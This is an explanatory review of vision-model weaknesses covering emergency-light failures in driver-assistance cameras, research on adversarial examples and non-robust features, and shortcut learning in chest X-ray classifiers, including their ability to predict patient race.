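The full remedy, called Caracetamol, runs two detectors on each frame. The original detector processes the untouched frame, so the system keeps every detection it would have made without the remedy. A retrained copy processes the denoised frame, and a final step combines the results. To make training images, the team added artificial emergency lights to about 27,500 night scenes from BDD100K. Images from a simple script that placed a red or blue glow at a random spot gave better results with the denoiser than images from a neural network trained to imitate real emergency lights.

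For YOLOv3, the denoiser and retraining together raised the lowest score from 0.18 to 0.59. The share of detections above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. Whether the change helps therefore depends on the threshold, although the original detector on the other path might restore some of the high scores. For Faster R-CNN, nearly all the improvement came from retraining.

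These measures cover only the confidence of car detections, not how often the retrained models detect a car where there is none. False detections are the framework's most obvious risk, because it keeps all the original detections and adds new ones. The reported 26 milliseconds per frame for YOLOv3 on one graphics card includes only the denoiser and one detector. Running the original detector as well would need extra time or hardware.

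### What the study leaves open about the Tesla crashes

In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, described the 16 crashes. All happened on controlled-access highways. Where video was available, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In most of the crashes, collision warnings sounded just before impact, and automatic braking intervened in about half. Many of the cars had therefore detected an obstacle, but too late. A fluctuating confidence score is one of many possible causes of such a delay.

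Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the paper, told WIRED that he suspected the lights because ambulances, police cars and fire engines differ in shape and size. But the vehicles had also stopped in or beside the road, and many driver-assistance systems of the time ignored stationary objects. NHTSA had dropped one crash from the group because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with its lights off, so the remaining crashes were selected partly for flashing lights and cannot show that the lights caused them.

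Nassi does not claim to know why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues write on their project page that Teslas combined camera data with data from other sensors, such as radar, and say they do not know why the radar failed to identify the vehicles. Tesla's detector may also have been trained on far more night-time road footage than the public detectors were.

In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. A system that recognises the lights may still not reliably detect the car beneath them, but it can at least slow down. When Feldman and colleagues reported their findings, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly when emergency lights were flashing. It did not name the systems or give a cause.

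NHTSA's final account of the investigation, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), focuses on the drivers. The agency found that Autopilot had not done enough to keep them attentive, and Tesla recalled the software. This helps explain why the drivers did not prevent the crashes, but not why the cars failed to avoid the vehicles. The document contains no finding on flashing lights or glare.

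Glare does feature in a later investigation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA examined nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. The software is supposed to detect when the cameras no longer provide a usable picture and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA began a more detailed stage of the investigation in March 2026. The case shows that failures arising in the camera are a practical concern for cars already on the road, although it does not concern emergency lights.

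### The regulator's letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a pattern of interference with police and other emergency workers. Some vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when a system cannot do its job even though no part is broken. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases". They are not rare on the road, but they can still be scarce in training data, as the gap in BDD100K illustrates. If anything, that scarcity strengthens NHTSA's complaint, because developers can predict that their vehicles will meet such scenes and collect the data in advance.

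The letter does not attribute the failures to glare or any other technical cause. The flares it mentions are road flares set out by emergency workers, not lens flare. A vehicle that blocks an ambulance may have detected it correctly and still stopped in a bad place. Investigators would need the recorded images and confidence scores from each incident to distinguish detection failures from bad stopping decisions.

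According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA announced later in July that it would update its guidance and open a public docket on subjects including interactions with emergency responders. California went further in September with a law that mostly takes effect in July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists requirements that include local technicians who can attend incidents, penalties for blocking emergency operations and wider reporting. These requirements deal with what happens once a vehicle is in the way, and the summary mentions no test of how flashing lights at night affect its cameras.

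## Image features that classifiers use and people cannot see

People at the roadside can see reflective strips and emergency lights, even if they misjudge how these will affect a camera, but other causes of error are too faint to see even in the finished image. Most of the evidence for these faint causes comes from *adversarial examples*, images that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model errs while people still see the original content. A *perturbation* is any change to an image, deliberate or not, including noise and blur.

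### The discovery in 2013

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with images that a network classified correctly. For each image, they chose a wrong label and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to the pixel values that would make the network give that label. The program found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier of the time, labelled one whole series of the altered images "ostrich". The average change for AlexNet was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

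One experiment compared designed changes with random ones, using small networks that read handwritten digits. The networks misread about 2% of ordinary test digits. Random noise with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel barely altered this, with error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%. Changes of about the same size, designed for each network, raised its error rate to 100%. In another test, the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, yet the network still got 51% of them right. A person judging by eye would have expected the strong noise to cause more errors than the small designed changes.

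Two networks can be vulnerable to some of the same perturbations even if they have no training images in common. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the training images. Perturbations designed for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in one trained on the second. When the team enlarged the same perturbations to a size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

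### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might sit in rare pockets, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which begins with a linear score. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the shift is

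shift = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The change to each value stays small, but the total grows with the number of values.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight in a linear classifier is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel out. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015.

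| How the values move | Shift in the score |
|---|---|
| All in the direction that raises the score | 5.9 |
| 67% in that direction, 33% against it | 2.0 |
| 51% in that direction, 49% against it | 0.12 |
| At random | typically 0.015, up or down |

Suppose the classifier converts its linear score s into a confidence score between 0 and 1 with the usual formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An image with s = −2 gets a confidence score of 0.12 for "pedestrian". The chosen change raises it to 0.98, while the random change leaves it at 0.12, although both move every value by one step and a person would notice neither.

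These weights are invented, but research on real networks supports the same conclusion. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tried to explain why classifiers that fail under worst-case changes are fairly robust to random noise. According to *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), the gap between the two kinds of robustness is typically of the order of the square root of the number of input values, even for a modern deep network on a large photo collection.

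Passing a noise test therefore gives a safety assessor almost no evidence about how the model will respond to a chosen change of the same size. More noise tests would not help much, since the largest shift in a million random trials in the example would be about 0.07. Stronger noise would not solve the problem either, because each pixel value would typically have to move by 388 steps to match the effect of the chosen change, and an 8-bit image has only 255. Testers have to find the direction of the change by calculating how the model's error responds to each pixel value. Training already uses this calculation, and it takes little computation for anyone with access to the parameters.

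Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to attack several kinds of model. A linear classifier that told threes from sevens with 1.6% errors got 99% of the altered digits wrong. The change was fairly large, at a quarter of the full range per pixel, but people could still read the digits. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have filtered them out. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate at 86% to 90%. Training on deliberately perturbed digits, known as *adversarial training*, cut it to 17.9% against the same kind of attack.

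The linear explanation is probably incomplete. It assumes that a deep network behaves almost like a linear classifier near an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic still shows that having many inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable, since plain linear classifiers fail too. But it does not explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns.

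### Features that are useful but not robust

One possible answer is that the faint patterns help the model get the right label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this claim precise. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call any function f that turns an image x into a number a feature. They scale it to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the whole collection, and then define three kinds:

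- A feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average, so that the mean of y·f(x) is above zero.
- A useful feature is *robust* if this still holds after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image, so that the mean of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) is also above zero.
- A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it predicts the label on unchanged images but fails under the worst allowed perturbation.

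The linear example shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose that the pixel values in pictures of cats are shifted on average half a step in the direction of the signs of their weights, and those in pictures of dogs half a step in the opposite direction. Nobody could see this difference, but added up over 150,528 values it gives an average score of +2.95 for cats and −2.95 for dogs, which separates the two classes. If an attacker moves every value in the cat pictures one step against the signs, their average score falls to −2.95, the same as for dogs.

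Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which perturbations people decide to allow. Ordinary training makes no such distinction.

### The training set with labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the faint patterns matched the labels. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a restricted version of the larger collection ImageNet. The procedure had four steps:

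1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each training image they picked a new label, usually a wrong one, and perturbed the image slightly until the classifier gave it that label.
3. They stored the perturbed image under the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now count as a cat.
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

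In one version, the researchers drew each new label at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog a cat. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

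A person who learned the ten classes from the random-label set would find no connection between pictures and labels, so they would do no better on CIFAR-10 than guessing, which would give 10% accuracy.

Accuracy was lower under the fixed rule, but the result is stronger evidence that classifiers use the faint patterns. If every training picture that looks like a dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible shape will call ordinary dogs cats, so its accuracy should fall to nearly zero. The new classifier labeled 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. It must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, although the visible shapes predicted the training labels just as consistently.

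In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained model to rebuild the training images so that they contained mainly the features that model relied on. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images resisted attacks much better than usual. The team concluded that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the network's design or the way it learns.

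### What follows if faint patterns predict the label

A classifier that uses patterns people cannot see is working correctly by the standard its developers set. As with the huskies in the snow, a high score on images from the same collection as the training images does not show that the model relies on what people would look at.

Tools that explain a model's decisions may not reveal the features that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that while a model depends on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can both make sense to people and describe the model faithfully. If a tool explains a "dog" label by highlighting the ears, it may omit a feature that mattered more. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss these features because their eyes are less acute or they cannot take in patterns spread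 over a whole image. People may not miss them entirely, since in one experiment they guessed the labels that models gave to most of the adversarial images better than chance.

Useful faint patterns would also explain why attacks carry over from one network to another, because networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set and found that those that learned the most from it were also the easiest to fool with images made for the original network. Engineers who install two different classifiers as a safeguard therefore can't assume that they will fail independently. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that combining networks gave little protection. A group of twelve misclassified 87.9% of altered digits even when the attack targeted only one member.

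The experiment showed that the patterns were "useful" for classifying ordinary test images, but those images came from the same collections as the training images. A faint pattern might reflect something about the animals, such as the fine texture of fur, or something about how people took and processed the photographs, and the accuracy figures don't show which. The difference matters for a car or a hospital, because a pattern that comes from the processing may disappear when the camera changes. The same uncertainty applies to X-ray classifiers, which can use signs that radiologists do not see.

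### The published discussion of 2019

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test the claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments with replies from the original team. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the experiment with the wrong-looking labels, so a simple mistake in the original study is unlikely. The researchers disagreed about what the result means.

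Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, looked for a less surprising explanation. When software pushes a dog picture towards the label "cat", it may also make the visible features slightly more cat-like. With random labels, these features start out unrelated to the label, so even a slight push gives the new classifier something to learn from. Goh found that such leaked features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version, which makes that version weak evidence on its own. He found no sign of leakage in the fixed-rule version, where the visible features are so strongly tied to the wrong label that a slight push cannot reverse them.

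Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that fooled the network they were designed for but not other networks. A new classifier trained on them learned nothing that worked on real images. He also built an artificial task with no non-robust features in the data. Networks still became vulnerable to attack if the training labels contained errors and the networks overfitted, meaning that they fitted accidental patterns in the training set. At least some adversarial examples are therefore defects of a model.

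The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They wrote that they had never meant to rule out defects or to blame the data alone. They claimed that fixing the defects would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. This claim is more modest than the title of the original paper suggests, and the fixed-rule experiment supports it well.

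Eric Wallace objected that the new classifier might just be copying the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* he trained classifiers on other kinds of wrong labels, such as a model's own mistakes, and they also did well on correctly labelled test images. The team replied that copying was close to their own hypothesis, since the copied features could not have worked on ordinary photographs unless they were useful there. That seems right, but Wallace's results also show that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible features. In the team's illustration, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs calls a horse on grass a frog. A second model trained on that mistake can learn the same association, even though the grass is visible to people. The case for invisible features also depends on the perturbation being too small to notice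 and the visible content pointing to the wrong label.

### Do the features help with anything else?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenged the description of these features as "useful". They pointed out that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the features only with supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled images. They reasoned that if the features carry real information about the objects, other training methods should be able to use them too.

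They prepared image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. Besides supervised learning, they used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered versions of the same image, a method that fills in hidden patches, and a method that removes added noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on top of each network and calculated

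relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the selected features / accuracy after training on natural images

Under the worst of the four methods, robust features scored 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and non-robust features scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Similarly, attacks carried over well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

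How much this undermines the earlier claim depends on the definition of a real feature. Li and colleagues count a feature as real only if all four methods can use it, which is stricter than requiring it to predict the label. They do not dispute that supervised networks can learn from non-robust features and classify ordinary images with them. The main comparison also favours supervised learning somewhat, because the features came from supervised networks. However, the team also tested features from the other three methods, and those did not transfer either.

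The results make it less likely that the faint patterns are real features of cats and dogs that people cannot see. This is little reassurance to someone assessing an ordinary supervised classifier, because the classifier may depend on such patterns either way, and a pattern that only one training method can use is a doubtful basis for a safety decision.

Li and colleagues also weakened the evidence from the companion experiment. When they repeated it with AutoAttack, a stronger and more reliable set of attacks, the classifiers trained on the rebuilt "robust" images resisted much less than the adversarially trained models used to build those images. With some training methods, the classifiers had almost no resistance. Cleaning up the data alone therefore does not seem to solve the problem. Researchers have not settled on a cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*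 (2025) proposes another candidate in its title. Superposition usually means that a network stores more features than it has units.

### Deliberate attacks and accidental failures

An attacker chooses small changes to an image that will mislead the model, while the changes caused by rain, dust and sensor noise do not depend on the model's weights. For the classifier with 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, software can find an adversarial example near almost any image, but ordinary test images rarely cause an error. The existence of adversarial examples therefore does not show how often a car's detector will fail on the road. A security assessor has to find out whether a harmful change exists, and a safety assessor concerned with accidents also needs to know how likely that change is.

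Good results in rain and noise also do not show that a system can withstand an attack, because accidental changes alter an image in only a few of the ways that cause errors.

Adversarial examples are still indirect evidence about accidents, because they show that a model depends on faint patterns. In real use, compression, noise suppression and sharpening alter every image systematically, rather than randomly from pixel to pixel, even without an attacker. In the linear example, a change that matched the harmful direction in only 51% of the values would shift the score eight times as far as typical random noise. A camera software update could also smooth away a faint pattern in every image. To check whether this happens to a given model, engineers could run the same raw recordings through the old and new processing and compare the model's confidence scores, even if the two versions look identical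 to them.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer made a broader version of this argument in the 2019 discussion. They see non-robust features as a special case of superficial correlations, which fail when conditions change, whether or not an attacker causes the change. They also warned that adversarial training can make a classifier worse at handling fog. Protecting a classifier against one kind of change may make it more vulnerable to another, so an assessor cannot judge its overall reliability by its resistance to attacks.

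### Where robustness stands in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is still a standard defence. It discourages a model from using non-robust features, but it can also lower accuracy on ordinary images, where those features help. RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks, measures their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares these models with ordinary ones, counts 98 RobustBench entries published from 2018 to 2024 for CIFAR-10, where attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It counts 30 for ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255.

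Progress on this ranking has levelled off, according to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, a 2025 conference paper by Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues. They think more data, larger models and more computing power may not close the gap. They also question the target, because the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. In one of their examples, a picture of a rose hip remains recognisable after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, each of which changes some pixel value by as much as 240/255. Another change of the same maximum size turns the picture into something else. A model that ignored every change of that size would misclassify this last picture, so perfect robustness by this measure may not be desirable.

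Their alternative takes direction into account by comparing each change to an image with the directions that lead to training images of other classes. A change that goes far towards one of them gets a high score. The three harmless changes to the rose hip image score between 0.38 and 1.30, and the one that alters the content scores 3.16. This helps assessors decide which changes a model ought to tolerate, but they still have to test whether the model tolerates them.

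Newer kinds of model have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two openly available models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, lost accuracy when images were perturbed to cause errors. Llama lost less, especially under stronger attacks, but it was also less accurate on unchanged images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that the weakness is widespread among convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers.

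Both question-answering models date from before 2025, so the results may not apply to the much stronger commercial models released in 2026, which may be harder to fool or may fail on different images. An outside assessor who cannot see a model's parameters cannot calculate the harmful direction, and has to estimate it from the model's answers or try images designed for another model.

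## X-ray classifiers that use signs radiologists do not see

Hospitals use different scanners and image processing, and their staff position patients differently. If one of these differences correlates with a disease in the training data, a classifier can use it as a shortcut, and the weakness shows up only at a hospital where the correlation does not hold. A radiologist who reviews the results at a hospital where it does hold sees mostly correct labels and cannot tell from the images that the classifier relied on something other than the disease.

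Researchers often measure these classifiers by the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH and Mount Sinai images to detect pneumonia and kept the Indiana images as an outside test. The table gives the AUCs.

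| Training images | New images from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals looked by far the best, with an AUC of 0.931, only because it was tested on a mix of images from the two. When tested on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the models trained on one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH, so knowing the hospital was a good guide to the label.

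A short calculation shows how good. For a rule that only says yes or no,

AUC = ½ × (1 + share of diseased images flagged − share of other images flagged)

Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia images in the two collections and 20.1% of the rest. A rule that predicts pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image and no pneumonia for every other image therefore has an AUC of ½ × (1 + 0.915 − 0.201), or about 0.86, using only the hospital where each image was taken. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

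A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A network trained to do this correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the test images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, which differ between hospitals. Radiologists see these tokens but ignore them. But the network did not need the tokens. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The team suggests that the network may have detected subtle differences in image processing or compression, which people would probably not notice.

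Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia models used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
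| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models scored higher on images from their training hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but this advantage disappeared on the Indiana images. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the models scored almost the same on both sets of images. The Indiana collection contains only 39 images with pneumonia, so the exact figures in the last column are uncertain, but all four drops in the unbalanced groups were statistically significant.

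The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The reversal is visible to anyone, but the team noticed it only when they went through the images by hand.

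### COVID-19 models from the first year of the pandemic

In 2020, many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so every systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 positive X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH.

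The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish images, because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Yet models trained on those images also did well on new images from their own collection and poorly on the other one. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also persisted when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" do not explain it.

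The team then looked for the cues with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a model's output. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the left-right tokens, the edges of the image and other areas that radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. Such maps are only suggestive, so the team checked them by editing the images. Swapping the tokens between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect on the negative image and none did on the positive one. The published figures describe a single pair of images, so they do not show how often swapping tokens has such a large effect.

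Testing a model on images from another collection does not expose every shortcut. In both collections, the networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both collections, a model can use it and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. That estimate is rough, because they did not measure how much of the performance on the other collection came from such shortcuts.

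These networks are old. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcuts were a major reason. The paper adds that more training data does not necessarily help. A million images from the same two sources would contain the same shortcut.

### Predicting race from scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that trained networks could predict patients' self-reported race from scans, although most radiologists believed that race was not visible in them. The researchers treat race as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry.

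Three of the study's nine collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University, together hold about 680,000 chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. The others contain chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand. The table gives the AUCs for recognising Black patients from chest X-rays, and for telling Black from White patients in the other images.

| Type of scan | New images from the same collection | Other collections |
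|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole examination | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram, whole examination | 0.81 | – |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | – |

Unlike the hospital shortcuts, this ability declined little at other hospitals, so testing there alone would not have revealed it.

Gichoya and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index, a measure of build, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, and the list of a patient's diseases reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65, far below the 0.95 or more that the networks achieved from chest X-rays. The networks also did well on patients with no recorded disease. When the researchers reduced the brightest parts of the image to hide differences in bone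 density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or one type of equipment still worked, so scanner differences cannot be the whole explanation.

These tests rule out simple explanations better than complicated ones. Body-mass index is a single number, so testing it does not rule out that a network uses the distribution of tissue visible in an X-ray. A network could also combine many weak signs. A network trained on a set with equal disease rates in each group reached an AUC of only 0.75, and the main text does not discuss why. A smaller training set might explain the drop, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

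The evidence that radiologists cannot tell race from a scan is also weaker than the evidence that the classifiers can. The paper relies on a widespread belief among radiologists that they cannot, and reports no experiment in which they tried.

### Images that no longer look like X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues next removed parts of the images to find out where the information was. Any image is a mixture of *spatial frequencies*. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, such as the broad shape of the chest, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. The team converted the X-rays into their frequencies, deleted those inside or outside a circle of a chosen diameter, converted the rest back into images and trained a new network on them.

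When only the low frequencies inside a circle were kept, the networks continued to work until the circle's diameter had shrunk to about ten and the image was badly blurred. More surprisingly, performance also remained high when all frequencies inside a circle of diameter 100 were removed, although no anatomy was recognisable. The radiologists on the team could not even tell that the picture was an X-ray.

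*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, reports that the AUC was still 0.63 to 0.66, slightly better than guessing, when images were reduced to four by four pixels. Blacking out any one of nine squares in the image barely affected the result. When a network was given only one square, the AUC for recognising White patients ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, compared with about 0.91 when only one square was missing. The top of the chest was the most informative area and the bottom the least.

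If a network trained on filtered X-rays can predict race, that shows only that the filtered images contain enough information to do so. A network trained on ordinary X-rays may use other frequencies. For a designer, the result mainly means that no simple filter will remove the information. Gichoya and colleagues could suppress it only by degrading the images so much that they would expect diagnosis to suffer too.

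### From predicting race to harming patients

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network learns about race from chest X-rays even when it is trained only to detect disease. They removed the last layer of a trained disease network, froze the rest and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer served as a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the internal values of a finished network. It recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, which showed that the disease network had retained information about race, although less than a network trained to predict race.

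To show that the information affects a diagnosis, researchers would still have to change the race-related signal and check whether the disease score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the tokens. That is hard when the signal is spread over the whole image.

Gichoya and colleagues say they did not establish any new difference in accuracy between racial groups. They cite Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that classifiers wrongly labelled Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male patients. Combining this with their own finding, they infer that models appear to use race to produce different results. That inference goes further than the evidence, because differences in care, labelling or disease could cause the same disparity.

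Their warning about human supervision is stronger. If a classifier made most of its errors on Black patients, a radiologist checking individual scans would not notice the pattern, because radiologists cannot see race in the scans and usually are not told it. Withholding patients' race from the classifier would not prevent such errors, because the classifier can recover race from the pixels. To find the pattern, someone has to link the results to patient records and compare error rates by racial group.

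Other kinds of scan may behave differently. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the networks only appeared to recognise race, and predicted it from other patient characteristics that vary between racial groups in large datasets. This does not explain the chest X-ray results.

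### Radiologists and networks on breast scans

Filtering by frequency can also show where people and networks rely on different details. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2020), Makino and colleagues filtered detail out of breast-cancer screening scans and compared how this affected radiologists and networks. They also compared which parts of the image each found most suspicious.

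For microcalcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium, radiologists and the networks both relied on fine detail, but on different parts of it. Some of the detail that the networks used lay outside the regions that radiologists found most suspicious. For soft-tissue lesions, such as lumps, the networks used fine detail that radiologists ignored.

Makino and colleagues call this second kind of detail spurious. The fact that radiologists don't use a detail is a good reason to suspect it, but it could still be a real sign that people miss, as with the faint patterns in photographs. The team also found that analysing all abnormalities together would have hidden the difference for soft-tissue lesions.

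### Large pretrained models in 2026

Developers now often start from a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. Its encoder turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier learns to make the diagnosis from it. Embeddings still contain race-related information, although pretraining on more varied images might be expected to weaken local shortcuts. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier research that found small but statistically significant differences between the embeddings of racial groups after accounting for other factors. The differences were larger in a foundation model than in a model built for a single disease.

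*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested nine public chest X-ray encoders on 13 findings. None showed a significant racial difference in AUC, but with every encoder, the false-positive rate differed significantly by race for at least 12 of the 13 findings. This rate is the share of patients without a finding whom the model flags as having it.

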